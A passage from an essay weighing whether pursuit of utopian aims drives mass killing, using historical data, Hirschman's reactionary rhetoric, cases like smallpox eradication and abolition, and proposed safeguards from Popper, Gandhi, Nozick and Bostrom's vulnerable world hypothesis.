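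Nuon Chea, the second-in-command of the Khmer Rouge, connected the goal and the threat many years later. In an interview that Kim quotes, he said that the project was "to transform the nature of society" and that it failed because enemy spies had sabotaged it from the start. Stalin's claim that the defeated classes would fight harder as socialism advanced follows the same logic. Robespierre is a less clear case, because foreign armies really were invading France in 1793.

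Leader Maynard allows for this explanation, accepting that what people try to secure depends on their account of the political community and its purposes. But he thinks the main cause is leaders' radical beliefs about how to protect a radical goal, rather than the goal itself. In a summary from King's College London (2022), he says that mass killings are "security-centric strategies" with "very few exceptions".

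If a historian treats every mention of a threat as a product of the utopian goal, no document could count against the theory that utopian aims caused the killing. When Nuon Chea blamed "spies", he was an old man trying to excuse a failed revolution, and spies were easier to blame than his own policies.

### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

A good test would measure two things separately, and before any crisis began. One is how far a government wants to remake society. The other is how far it already accepts hardline ideas about security. Governments fall into four groups:

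| | Hardline about security | Not hardline |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants to remake society** | Cambodia, 1975–79 | Tanzania in the 1970s |
| **Does not** | Guatemala, 1978–83 | Most democracies |

Tanzania's socialist government moved more than five million people into planned villages, and its officials burned down some of the houses of people who refused to go. The policy caused much hardship, but the government did not carry out a mass killing. If utopian aims were deadly by themselves, governments like Tanzania's should kill far more often than governments that do not try to remake society. If Leader Maynard is right, the governments on the left side of the table should kill more, and utopian aims should make little further difference. If the explanation is purely strategic, neither kind of idea should matter much once researchers allow for the military danger each government actually faced.

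If the combined explanation is right, utopian governments should become hardline more often than others under the same pressure, and they should do so before the killing starts. To test this, researchers would need police reports and private letters as well as speeches, since a leader may invent threats for the public. If Stalin had privately dismissed the plots he denounced in public, that would favour an explanation based on power. But his surviving letters to colleagues mostly show the same suspicions as his speeches, which suggests he believed much of what he said publicly.

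Kim also found that revolutionary leaders were more likely to begin mass killings whether or not their country was at war, which counts against a purely strategic explanation. The risk was highest just after the revolution, fell, and then rose again once a leader had been in power for about six years. By then most real counter-revolutionaries should have been dead or in exile. The later rise is consistent with a government that keeps finding new enemies because society still falls short of the ideal, but also with an ageing ruler worried about his rivals.

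### How much killing had no utopian aim

Harff lists 37 genocides and politicides that began between 1955 and 2001, with a total of between 10.7 and 17.2 million victims. For six of them, her upper estimate is at least a million victims.

| Episode | Estimated deaths | Was the government trying to build a new society? |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.9–3.5 million | Yes |
| Pakistan, 1971 | 1–3 million | No, it was trying to stop Bangladesh from seceding |
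| Sudan, from 1983 | 2 million | Partly, as Islamists took power in 1989, but it was mainly fighting southern rebels |
| Afghanistan, 1978–92 | 1.8 million | At first, but most people died in a war against rebels led by Soviet troops |
| Indonesia, 1965–66 | 0.5–1 million | No, the army was destroying the Communist Party |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 0.5–1 million | No, its leaders were trying to keep power |

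The share of deaths due to utopian governments depends on which governments count as utopian. Cambodia, the two Chinese episodes on the list, Ethiopia and revolutionary Iran account for between 22% and 26% of deaths. Adding Afghanistan raises this to between 36% and 39%, and adding Sudan's Islamists and the war in Marxist-ruled Angola raises it to more than half. On the narrowest count, utopian governments killed about twice as many people per episode as the others, but without Cambodia their average is lower than that of the others.

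A list that began earlier would look worse for utopians. Leader Maynard describes the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao as arguably the three most destructive in history. Stalin and Mao were certainly trying to create a new society, and Weitz counts Hitler's racial state as a utopia too, though it promised nothing to most of humanity. Harff also counts only deliberate destruction, so her figures leave out the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which by even the lowest estimate killed about as many people as her whole total. But the earlier record also includes the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where forced labour for rubber profits, and the hunger and disease that came with it, killed millions.

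Utopian governments are therefore responsible for a large share of the worst cases, although they are a minority of the governments that have committed mass killings. If nobody with a plan for a perfect society had held power after 1955, and no one else had killed in their place, between a fifth and two-fifths of the people killed in the cases on Harff's list would have lived, on the two narrower counts. Generals would still have attacked Bangladesh, and officials would still have organised the Rwandan genocide.

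## Is the warning unfair to people who want large change?

Opponents of change were calling reformers murderous dreamers long before Stalin or Mao. In 1849 the French socialist Auguste Blanqui complained that enemies who accused him of inciting violence had nailed the word "utopia" to his forehead and made it mean "murderer". In the same passage, quoted by Chrostowska in *Utopia in the Age of Survival*, he said there were no utopians of that sort, only thinkers who dream of a more fraternal society. His complaint is weak evidence that the charge was unfair, since he spent much of his life organising armed conspiracies and wanted a revolutionary dictatorship. But people also called it utopian to want to end slavery or give women the vote, and anyone making the anti-utopian argument should be able to distinguish these campaigners from Blanqui.

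### Three ready-made objections

The economist Albert Hirschman, who left Germany when the Nazis took power, found three objections that recur against very different reforms. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), he examined the reactions to equal civil rights after the French Revolution, the spread of the vote in the nineteenth century, and the modern welfare state. The three objections became the subject of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991).

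The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing fundamental. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something people have already won, as when critics say that the welfare state threatens individual liberty. The claim that utopians create the evil they oppose is the perversity thesis applied to a whole society.

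Hirschman thought the perversity argument was popular because it lets critics praise a reformer's goal, which the public usually likes, while rejecting everything he proposes. He thought it also makes critics seem to see what everyone else has missed. His examples include Friedrich Schiller, the creator of Posa, who wrote in 1793 that the French attempt at liberty had thrown much of Europe back into barbarism.

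The perversity thesis can itself lead to cruel policies. Critics of England's old Poor Laws, which topped up low wages from local taxes, said that relief encouraged idleness and so created the poverty it was meant to cure. Parliament accepted this argument and in 1834 made the workhouse the main form of help. Workhouses separated families and made the poor wear special clothing, to deter anyone who could manage without help. They were so harsh that they discredited the argument for decades. The economist Mark Blaug re-examined the old system in 1963 and concluded that parishes had mostly been responding to low wages and seasonal unemployment, not causing them. By 1984 the American writer Charles Murray was using the same argument as the Poor Laws' critics against the welfare state: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

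### How to recognise a sound warning

A clichéd objection can still be right. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790, three years before the Terror, that the French Revolution would end in the rule of a small clique, and Hirschman called his foresight uncanny. Burke even described how a popular general could win the army's loyalty and become master of the state. Napoleon took power nine years later. In 1845 the young Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt was just as sure that "the despotism of the masses" would bring tyranny, but Switzerland adopted a democratic constitution three years later and has remained a democracy since. Burke had named a danger that people could watch for, while Burckhardt's prediction applied to any country that let ordinary men vote.

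How much we can learn from a warning also depends on how often the critic gives it. Suppose that 5 out of 100 reforms backfire. A critic who warns against all 100 will predict all 5 failures, but his warning against any particular reform gives us no reason to put its chance of backfiring above 5%. If another critic warns against only 10 reforms and 4 of them backfire, her next warning is worth taking seriously.

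A sound warning also has to fit the historical evidence. Both conservative and radical commentators in Colombia said that a 1936 land reform had backfired because landowners evicted their tenants to stop them from becoming owners. Hirschman examined the historical record and concluded that these commentators had maligned the law unfairly and that it had achieved a good deal. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion about more recent debates. He finds that evidence sometimes supports the three objections, but that people often make them without any.

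Hirschman accepted that reforms can backfire but thought they rarely do, mainly because governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps and can correct their mistakes. More often, a side effect only reduces the benefit. Seatbelts may make some drivers careless, for example, but they are unlikely to increase the total number of deaths. This reasoning applies to most reforms, but not to a plan to remake a whole society at once while silencing anyone who reports a mistake. An anti-utopian can therefore agree with Hirschman about ordinary reforms and say that her warning is about plans of this kind.

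Hirschman came close to giving that warning himself. In a later article in The American Prospect, he listed clichés that reformers use, such as the claims that history is on their side and that all good things go together. He thought the second was especially risky. Reformers who believe that a reform can't conflict with anything valuable may come to feel that nothing should stand in its way. When a conflict does appear, they may turn against whatever is blocking the reform and decide that the end justifies the means. Hirschman advised reformers to look for the drawbacks of their own proposals, but not for so long that they never act.

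### Two total aims that succeeded

Defenders of large change can point to cases where people set out to end an evil completely and succeeded. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1965 the microbiologist René Dubos predicted that programmes to eradicate diseases would end up as curiosities on library shelves, "just as have all social utopias". Two years later the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox. The last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977.

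The campaign to eradicate smallpox pursued a total aim without needing total control. Health workers had expected to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. When the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine in Nigeria in 1966, he vaccinated only the people around each known case, and the outbreaks stopped. This method worked because smallpox spreads fairly slowly, causes an obvious rash, and infects only humans. It also allowed most people to refuse the vaccine without endangering the campaign.

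The exceptions were people who lived near the last cases, because a single missed infection could restart the epidemic. In India and Bangladesh between 1973 and 1975, some vaccination teams broke into houses at night and held people down. Trying to end *all* of something carries this danger, even when the aim is this good. But the teams had no reason to continue once the disease was gone.

Legal slavery had looked even more permanent than smallpox. In 1763 Adam Smith told his students in Glasgow that slavery would almost certainly never disappear everywhere. Seventy years later the British Parliament passed a law to free about 800,000 people in its colonies. It paid their owners £20 million and gave the freed people nothing. Most of them had to work for their old masters until 1838. Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery, in 1981.

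These aims had three features that most plans for a perfect society lack. They were limited, since a government could abolish slavery without deciding how people should live afterwards. They had a visible end point. They did not require any class of people to disappear, because slaveholders only had to stop owning people. Stalin's order of 1937 to end subversion "once and for all" had none of these features. Nobody could tell, for example, when the last disloyal thought had gone.

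A campaign can meet a bounded goal and still leave much of the harm in place. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021, long after the last law permitting slavery had gone. These three features are also not enough to make a campaign safe, because people must be able to say that the plan is failing. In 1958 the Chinese government set out to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain. The aim was about as clear as ending smallpox and threatened no group of people. But sparrows also eat insects, which multiplied and attacked the crops, and the government did not call off the campaign until 1960.

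### Whether the Civil War changes the answer

In the United States, abolition came through a war that killed roughly 700,000 people. Some American historians of the 1930s and 1940s thought the war was avoidable and blamed fanatics on both sides, including abolitionists who refused to compromise. If these historians were right, abolition is a poor example of a total aim achieved safely.

But the Southern states started the war, not the abolitionists. They left the Union to protect slavery and fired the first shots while Abraham Lincoln was still promising not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. Lincoln also tried the cautious alternative of paying for emancipation. His plan to pay slaveholders in Delaware, which had fewer than 2,000 enslaved people, did not have enough votes to pass. In December 1862 he proposed a constitutional amendment to pay any state that abolished slavery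 before 1900, but Congress did not adopt it.

Lincoln's timetable also shows the harm caution can do. About four million Americans were enslaved, and if that number had fallen steadily to zero between 1863 and 1900, they would have spent a combined 74 million more years in slavery. An anti-utopian has to count those years as well as the war dead.

The North also stopped fighting when the Confederate armies surrendered. It held the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, for two years and then released him. This is a clear example of the limited aims Popper favored. But the federal government gave up protecting the freed people in 1877, and Southern states then took away their votes and let lynch mobs go unpunished.

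Haiti is a harder case for defenders of large change. Enslaved people there rose in 1791, won their freedom, and defeated an army that Napoleon sent to regain control. In 1804 their leader, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French, several thousand people. Ending slavery did not require these killings, and they followed massacres by French commanders. Still, the example shows that people who achieve a just and limited aim may not stop there.

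### What waiting costs

Existing injustice kills people every year, usually without a campaign or an order that historians can identify. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared India with China. India had avoided anything like the famine of the Great Leap Forward, but in the mid-1980s its yearly death rate was 12 per thousand, against 7 in China. In a population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million additional deaths a year. Drèze and Sen concluded that ordinary deprivation in India was killing as many people every eight years, about 31 million, as the Chinese famine had killed in total.

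The comparison is a strong reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is safe, but a weaker defence of revolution. China reduced its death rate largely through rural clinics, clean water and vaccination, none of which requires abolishing private farming. The Indian state of Kerala had similar success under governments that voters could remove. Popper also argued for action, in the form of piecemeal reform.

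Governments have also killed large numbers of people to *prevent* a utopia, as Indonesia's army did when it destroyed the Communist Party in the 1960s. In *Liberalism Against Itself* (2023), the American historian Samuel Moyn argues that Berlin, Popper and other intellectuals who warned against utopia provided a rationale for a Cold War struggle that "unnecessarily killed millions". More broadly, he argues that liberals used to believe in progress and collective emancipation but abandoned both out of fear of the Soviet Union. In *Is Liberalism a Politics of Fear?*, an interview with Steinmetz-Jenkins, he says that these writers failed to defend the welfare states being built at the time, which left liberals unprepared for attacks from free-market politicians.

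Stephen Holmes, reviewing Moyn's book in the London Review of Books, finds the basis for the charge about killing unclear. He notes that Moyn mentions Berlin's support for the Vietnam War in a footnote but says little else about his subjects' views on war. Holmes also shows that Moyn repeatedly withdraws his generalisations. For example, Moyn says that Cold War liberalism "collapsed into neoliberalism", then admits that its leading thinkers never became neoliberals. The historian David Bell points out in *The Anti-Liberal*, published in Liberties, that Moyn has said elsewhere that liberals lost their way a century before the Cold War.

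The influence of the anti-utopians is also hard to establish. By Moyn's own account, liberal governments built the largest and most egalitarian welfare states in their history while Popper and Berlin were warning against utopia. The warning evidently did not prevent large reforms then, though Moyn may be right that it gave later politicians little reason to protect them.

Quillette's *Liberalism Against Utopianism* (2023) objects instead that Moyn complains that believing in human limits has gloomy consequences but doesn't show that the limits are false. This is fair, since wishing for progress does not make it possible. But some supposed limits do turn out to be false, as Dubos's did, and people can only find this out by testing them.

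Hartman (2024), in *Liberalism during Its Respectable Era*, takes Moyn's side and attributes millions of deaths in Southeast Asia to the cautious liberalism that other scholars admire. He adds that Max Weber, the advocate of responsibility, supported Germany's entry into the First World War, while György Lukács, a Hungarian philosopher who later backed the Bolsheviks, opposed it. These facts count against the people more than against their arguments. Berlin's case against killing for distant goals was a good reason to oppose a war that killed Vietnamese villagers to stop communism from spreading to other countries, but he did not apply it to that war.

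### Utopias without a master plan

Popper's critics also say that he attacked only one kind of utopian. In *Picture Imperfect* (2005), the American historian Russell Jacoby distinguishes blueprint utopians, who may specify even the hours of meals, from what he calls iconoclastic ones. The iconoclasts long for a better society but refuse to describe it, much as Jewish tradition forbids images of God. People with no design can't force others to fit it, but they can still concentrate power, as the Bolsheviks did without a detailed design. A vague ideal may even make a leader harder to hold to account, because nobody can show that he has failed to deliver it.

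The British sociologist Ruth Levitas treats utopia as a method. *Is There a Place for Utopia?* (Chrostowska, 2021) explains that the method is to imagine a society rebuilt as a whole while treating the picture as a hypothesis open to criticism. Someone might ask how schools, wages and family life would have to change if nobody worked more than twenty hours a week, then revise the answer when a nurse explains how the limit would affect her ward. A utopian who works this way has no reason to silence her. Levitas's method avoids Popper's objection as long as people keep treating the result as a hypothesis, which is harder once a party has campaigned on it.

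Other utopians practise a better way of living now instead of waiting for a new society. Zárate (2025), in *Here and Now*, argues that scholars have overlooked Black American traditions of doing this. Such practice meets Herzen's demand that the people doing the work should get some of the benefit.

In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright asked whether an alternative institution would be desirable, whether it would work, and whether people could get there from where they are. He looked for working examples, including Wikipedia, the worker-owned Mondragon companies in Spain, and the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents helped to decide the city's budget. Wright wanted to replace capitalism, but he doubted that a sudden break could do it democratically. Even if socialism would eventually make most people better off, he argued, their living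 standards would probably fall during the change, and voters would withdraw their support before the benefits arrived.

Popper could have approved of almost everything on Wright's list. But Wright's long-term goal affects which small steps he would choose, so he could answer an anti-utopian who said he had simply renamed piecemeal reform. A reformer who only wants to reduce unemployment might subsidise any employer, while Wright would favour a cooperative, because he wants to learn whether workers can run a large company.

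People who expect technology to transform human life, for instance by ending ageing, face the charge of ruthlessness more directly. Sand (2024) replies in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* that most of them promote their ideas in ordinary democratic ways, through research, lobbying and persuasion. He also finds that many urge caution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an imaginary letter from a happier future, advises readers to "go easy on your paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well. Sand answers the charge that these visionaries mainly want to get rich by arguing that people with modest plans can have selfish motives too.

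Sand's reply answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it answers the tragic version of the argument, because Robespierre also sounded humane before he had power. Sand concedes more on elitism, accepting that a few wealthy and well-connected people have great influence over which futures are discussed and built, and that even lawful methods may push aside the concerns of everyone else.

### Kołakowski's two temperaments

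The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski defended both utopia and scepticism. As a dissident Marxist in the late 1950s, he argued that a goal that is impossible now may become possible only if people demand it while it is still impossible. He went into exile after the Communist authorities drove him out of his university post in 1968. In a 1982 lecture, "The Death of Utopia Reconsidered", he said that any attempt to create universal brotherhood through institutions would lead to despotism. But he also thought a society of sceptics would stagnate. He didn't expect anyone to combine the two outlooks, so he wanted utopians and sceptics to keep quarrelling.

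Weber and Berlin made similar concessions. Weber said near the end of *Politics as a Vocation* that people would not have achieved the possible if they had not repeatedly reached for the impossible. In a passage that Chrostowska quotes, Berlin allowed that the passionate pursuit of unattainable ideals may "break open the barriers of blind tradition".

Kołakowski's position is more demanding than it sounds, because the quarrel between utopians and sceptics can continue only if neither side can silence the other. Utopians can have a place in public life only if sceptics can vote them out, and sceptics have to tolerate people whose demands they find absurd. The Indonesian army did not show that tolerance.

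### The warning in a city election

In November 2025 Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won New York's mayoral election with just over half the vote. He had promised to freeze the rent on about a million regulated apartments, make buses free, provide free child care and open city-owned grocery shops. Quillette's *Against Utopianism* treats his victory as part of a recurring "dream of purity" that every generation suffers for. It then discusses Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, but mentions none of his campaign promises.

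The essay's best point is about activists who decide that voters who disagree with them don't understand their own interests. Berlin's imagined leader reasoned the same way. But the voters had agreed with Mamdani, and they could change their minds in four years. His programme was also easy to check and reversible, and he needed the state government's consent for the new income taxes he wanted. Few of the conditions that made utopian governments dangerous were present.

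The essay says it isn't predicting an American gulag and claims only that decent people can "talk themselves into nearly anything". That is also true of Mamdani's opponents, so it isn't a reason to vote for or against him. A warning about rents would have been much more useful, because a critic could have described a mechanism and given a figure, and New Yorkers could find out whether the warning came true. The economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found that when San Francisco extended rent control in 1994, the affected landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, partly by selling to owner-occupiers. Tenants who already had controlled apartments benefited, but rents across the city rose by about 5%. New York's rules make such sales harder, so the effect there might be smaller.

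The essay also gives the West credit for abolishing slavery. At the time, many respectable people thought the campaigners for immediate abolition were dangerous fanatics. In 1835 a Boston mob seized one of these campaigners, the newspaper editor William Lloyd Garrison, and dragged him through the streets with a rope around him.

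## Can a great evil be fought without repeating it?

William Lloyd Garrison wanted slavery to end immediately and everywhere, but he believed that nobody should use force, even against a slaveholder. In 1838 he helped found a society whose members promised not to fight in wars, hold political office or sue anyone in court. These promises made it very hard for him to become a tyrant, but they left him little except words to fight slavery with. The number of enslaved Americans rose from about 2.5 million in 1840 to 4 million in 1860, and when the Civil War came, Garrison supported the Union.

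Other people who want to end a great evil have proposed different limits on themselves. Each limit blocks a particular step of the anti-utopian argument, such as giving the goal unlimited value or concentrating power. But any of these limits, if strict enough to stop a fanatic, may also stop someone with a good reason to act.

### Fighting concrete evils

Popper told reformers to work for "the elimination of concrete evils" rather than for abstract goods. For him, an evil is concrete if people are suffering from it now and can describe it to those who are not. Reformers should choose the most urgent evil, persuade others that it can be eliminated, and attack it directly. To end poverty, for example, they should guarantee everyone a minimum income without first designing a wholly good society.

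The rule blocks the first two steps of the argument, because the goal is within reach and patients can say whether a new hospital has helped them. Popper also rejected the reasoning that gives a perfect future unlimited value. Like Herzen, he refused to treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however many of them would benefit.

But a war on a concrete evil can itself become total. On the first day of the Second World War, President Roosevelt asked all sides not to bomb civilians, and Britain agreed. By February 1942 British bombers had orders to attack the morale of German civilians, and in March 1945 American planes burned about 100,000 people to death in Tokyo in one night. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb had joined for fear that Germany would get one first, according to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but they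 carried on after Germany's defeat. Popper said in 1947 that the spirit of Hitlerism "won its greatest victory over us" when the Allies used the weapons that Hitler had led them to develop. The Allies' limited aim gave them a point at which to stop, but it did little to restrain them before then.

The same gap appears without a world war. Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after promising to suppress illegal drugs within six months, and by the government's own count the police killed more than 6,000 people in the campaign. Drug addiction is a concrete evil, and shooting dealers is a very direct way to fight it. Popper would have objected that reformers must act "without creating worse evils", a condition from the same lecture that is at least as important as the rule itself.

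Some evils, such as white rule in South Africa, also can't be removed piece by piece. In 1983 the white government adopted a constitution that gave the Coloured and Indian minorities their own chambers of parliament but gave the black majority nothing. The reform helped to set off an uprising, because it confirmed the exclusion of most of the population. When South Africans of all races voted in 1994, negotiators had reduced the risk in other ways, by guaranteeing five years of shared government and protecting civil servants' jobs. Popper could have accepted this, since *The Open Society and Its Enemies* even allows violence against a tyranny that blocks peaceful reform, provided that the violence aims only to make such reform possible.

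### Hope without force

Popper asked reformers to stop working for a distant ideal. Jones (2022) argues in *Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope*, a chapter of his book *Apocalypse without God*, that they can keep hoping for one if they give up their confidence in achieving it. He draws on Jewish and Christian writers who had to live with failed prophecies of a perfect kingdom. In 132 AD, for instance, Simon bar Kokhba, whose followers hailed him as the Messiah, led a revolt against Rome that ended in slaughter and exile. Some rabbis argue that God forbids people to force the Messiah's coming.

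Jones takes three principles from these traditions. People should embrace utopian hope, accept that they know very little about the ideal or how to reach it, and recognise how dangerous it is to force it into existence. He adds a "principle against utopian violence", under which nobody can justify violence on the grounds that it will help bring about utopia. Like Berlin, he points out that such violence does certain harm for an uncertain benefit. He does accept that violence may be justified to stop an aggressor or end slavery.

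Jones argues that even if nobody can prove a revolutionary's project will fail, that gives people no reason to believe in it. An ideal for a whole country also needs the cooperation of people with quite different hopes, or none, and the revolutionary would have to coerce them.

The principle allows people to be inspired by a vision but not to use it as an excuse. Some Union soldiers believed they were fighting in an apocalyptic struggle, but ending slavery could justify the war, whatever they expected to follow. The drawback is a loss of urgency. As Jones notes, the belief that a crisis has brought the ideal within reach moves people to bold action and also makes them dangerous.

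Leaders can evade the principle by describing each killing as defence against a present threat, as Stalin did, so somebody else has to judge the threat. Popper borrowed two rules from the courts, that one should hear both sides and that nobody is a good judge in his own case. He wanted national and international institutions to distinguish aggression from defence.

### The right to leave

One of Jones's examples is Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island in the seventeenth century. Williams thought most of his neighbours were damned and told them so, but he gave them full religious freedom. He believed that a damned neighbour might convert tomorrow and that persecution would corrupt the church.

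In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick turned an arrangement of this kind into a general theory. He thought no single kind of life could be best for people as different as Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and the reader's parents, so he proposed a framework of separate communities. Each may ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members can leave. The freedom to leave prevents the pursuit of an ideal from leading to concentrated power, because a founder has to keep persuading followers to stay.

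Someone has to make sure that people can leave a utopian community. In the 1970s the Peoples Temple, an American sect that preached racial equality and shared property, built a commune in the jungle of Guyana. Its leaders took away members' passports and posted armed guards. When the US congressman Leo Ryan visited in November 1978, more than a dozen members asked to go home with him. Gunmen from the commune killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip, and more than 900 people died at the settlement that day, most of them from poison.

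The right to leave therefore needs an enforcer stronger than any of the communities, which brings back some of the concentrated power the framework was meant to avoid. Nozick recognised the problem but had little to add to familiar remedies such as federations and checks and balances. Still, an authority whose only job is to get people out safely is much easier to watch than one that directs everybody's work.

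It is harder to limit an authority to protecting people's freedom to leave their communities. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court heard from several men who had been expelled from a Hutterite colony, a religious farming community with common property, for joining another church. They wanted a share of what they had helped to build, but the court refused because they had agreed that the colony owned everything. If people who leave get nothing, many will stay. But an authority that requires communities to pay those who leave, or to teach children enough to live elsewhere, is soon deciding how all the communities must live.

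### Gandhi's seed and tree

Mohandas Gandhi wanted to prevent violent means from changing the people who use them. His *Hind Swaraj* (1909) is a dialogue in which a reader argues that Indians may drive out the British by any means, including force. Gandhi replies that the means are like a seed and the end like a tree, so nobody can plant one kind and grow another. He gives the example of a man who wants somebody else's watch. The watch is stolen property if he fights for it, his own if he pays for it, and a gift if he pleads for it. How he gets the watch also affects his relationship with its former owner.

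In February 1922, Gandhi called off his national campaign of disobedience because a crowd of his supporters had burned down a police station at Chauri Chaura and killed more than twenty policemen. His decision dismayed colleagues who thought the campaign was close to winning. Max Weber had argued that a leader must satisfy his followers' desire for revenge or lose them. Gandhi was willing to give up the campaign rather than let the violence continue, and India did not become independent for another 25 years.

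The best evidence that non-violence works comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. The non-violent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan thought the main reason was that non-violent campaigns attract more people, since old people, parents and the cautious can join a strike but not a guerrilla army. Five years after a successful non-violent campaign, a country had a 57% chance of being a democracy, compared with less than 6% after a successful violent one.

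The second comparison roughly matches Gandhi's prediction. But people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, and democracy would be unlikely in such places anyway. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) also found that many campaigns classed as non-violent included riots and stone-throwing, and that riots made authoritarian governments more likely to liberalise. Some of the campaigns now counted as evidence for Gandhi's method were violent enough that he would have cancelled them.

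Non-violence has also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, partly because governments had learned how to divide and outlast them. Violent campaigns did even worse, with only 8% succeeding in the same period.

The hardest case for Gandhi is an enemy who wants people dead and doesn't need their cooperation. In November 1938 he advised Germany's Jews to resist Hitler without violence, even if it ended in a general massacre. The philosopher Martin Buber, who had fled Germany that year, replied that martyrdom that nobody sees has no effect. Non-violence could still work for people whose loyalty the Nazis wanted. In 1943 hundreds of non-Jewish wives gathered outside the Berlin building where police were holding their Jewish husbands, and the regime released nearly all the men, although historians disagree about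 whether the protest was the reason. Most of Hitler's victims had no such protection, and it took armies to stop him.

### Scruples against a ruthless enemy

If some enemies have to be fought with weapons, the people who fight them need another way to stay decent. The American political theorist Joshua Cherniss looks for it in their character. His *Liberalism in Dark Times* (2021) starts from a dilemma liberals faced between the world wars. If they copied the methods of Fascists and Communists, they would destroy what they were defending, but if they kept their scruples, they might lose.

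Cherniss argues that liberals had relied too much on institutions and principles, which a ruthless person can use or ignore. He recommends a liberal *ethos*, a settled way of behaving that includes patience, self-doubt and a refusal to treat opponents as mere obstacles. His models are Raymond Aron, Albert Camus, Reinhold Niebuhr and Isaiah Berlin, and he traces their outlook partly to Weber's ethic of responsibility. Niebuhr, an American theologian, gave up pacifism and supported the war against Hitler. In 1952 he warned that if the United States perished in the Cold War, the primary cause would be its own blindness, brought on by hatred and vanity, and the enemy's ruthlessness would be only a secondary cause.

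Unlike Gandhi's method, Cherniss's safeguard of good character leaves people able to fight. But it is unreliable, as Berlin's support for the Vietnam War shows. Hayek's point about promotion is another problem, because an organisation that needs cruelty will pass over patient and self-doubting people.

Winston Churchill's conduct suggests that a leader's character restrains him best when an institution makes him answer for his actions. In 1940 his government locked up more than a thousand people without trial, including the British Fascist leader Oswald Mosley. Members of parliament kept asking about the detainees, and a committee reviewed their cases. In November 1943 the government released Mosley despite large protests, and Churchill described imprisonment without charge as "in the highest degree odious". That same month his government began a long series of bombing raids on Berlin, whose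 residents had no member of parliament to ask questions for them.

### A danger that only near-total control could prevent

All these safeguards assume that people can let some evil continue without disaster. Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if they could not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this story, governments ban glass, pay informers and execute offenders on the spot, but many cities are still destroyed.

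His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance greatly improve. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over ten years. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

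Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining eight would still destroy eight cities. To have an even chance of stopping all 8,000, the police would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one. Ordinary policing can't be that reliable, so Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Computers analyze the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. The system would have cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output when he wrote.

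Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live better. Yet such a system would take years to build, and warning of a threat might come only days ahead. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it switched off, but admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build it.

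The earlier safeguards offer little help here. Popper's concrete evils are ones that people already suffer from, and nobody has suffered from an undiscovered invention. Jones's principle rules out violence for the sake of utopia, but here the violence is meant to prevent a disaster. Nobody can leave a world government. Success would also be hard to check, because twenty years without an attack could mean that the system worked or that the danger never existed. Time limits fail too. Roman dictators held emergency power for no more than six months, a custom that lasted for centuries until Sulla ignored it, but a black ball with no technical remedy would create a permanent emergency.

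Bostrom suggests that the system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it. If there were five, and each had a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands over a decade, the chance that all five would do so is 1 in 100,000. But if each would approve a justified request 95% of the time, all five would approve it only 77% of the time, which is far less reliable than the danger requires. The five may also lose their independence, since a party that controls the government can often appoint the heads of all of them.

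In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If living under such surveillance turned one more person in a million against humanity, there would be 16,000 potential destroyers instead of 8,000. There would still be fewer attacks than without surveillance if it stopped more than half of them. But if there were no "black ball", a technology that would destroy civilization by default, surveillance would have made 8,000 people that desperate without any benefit. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, to find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them, and work to reduce totalitarianism.

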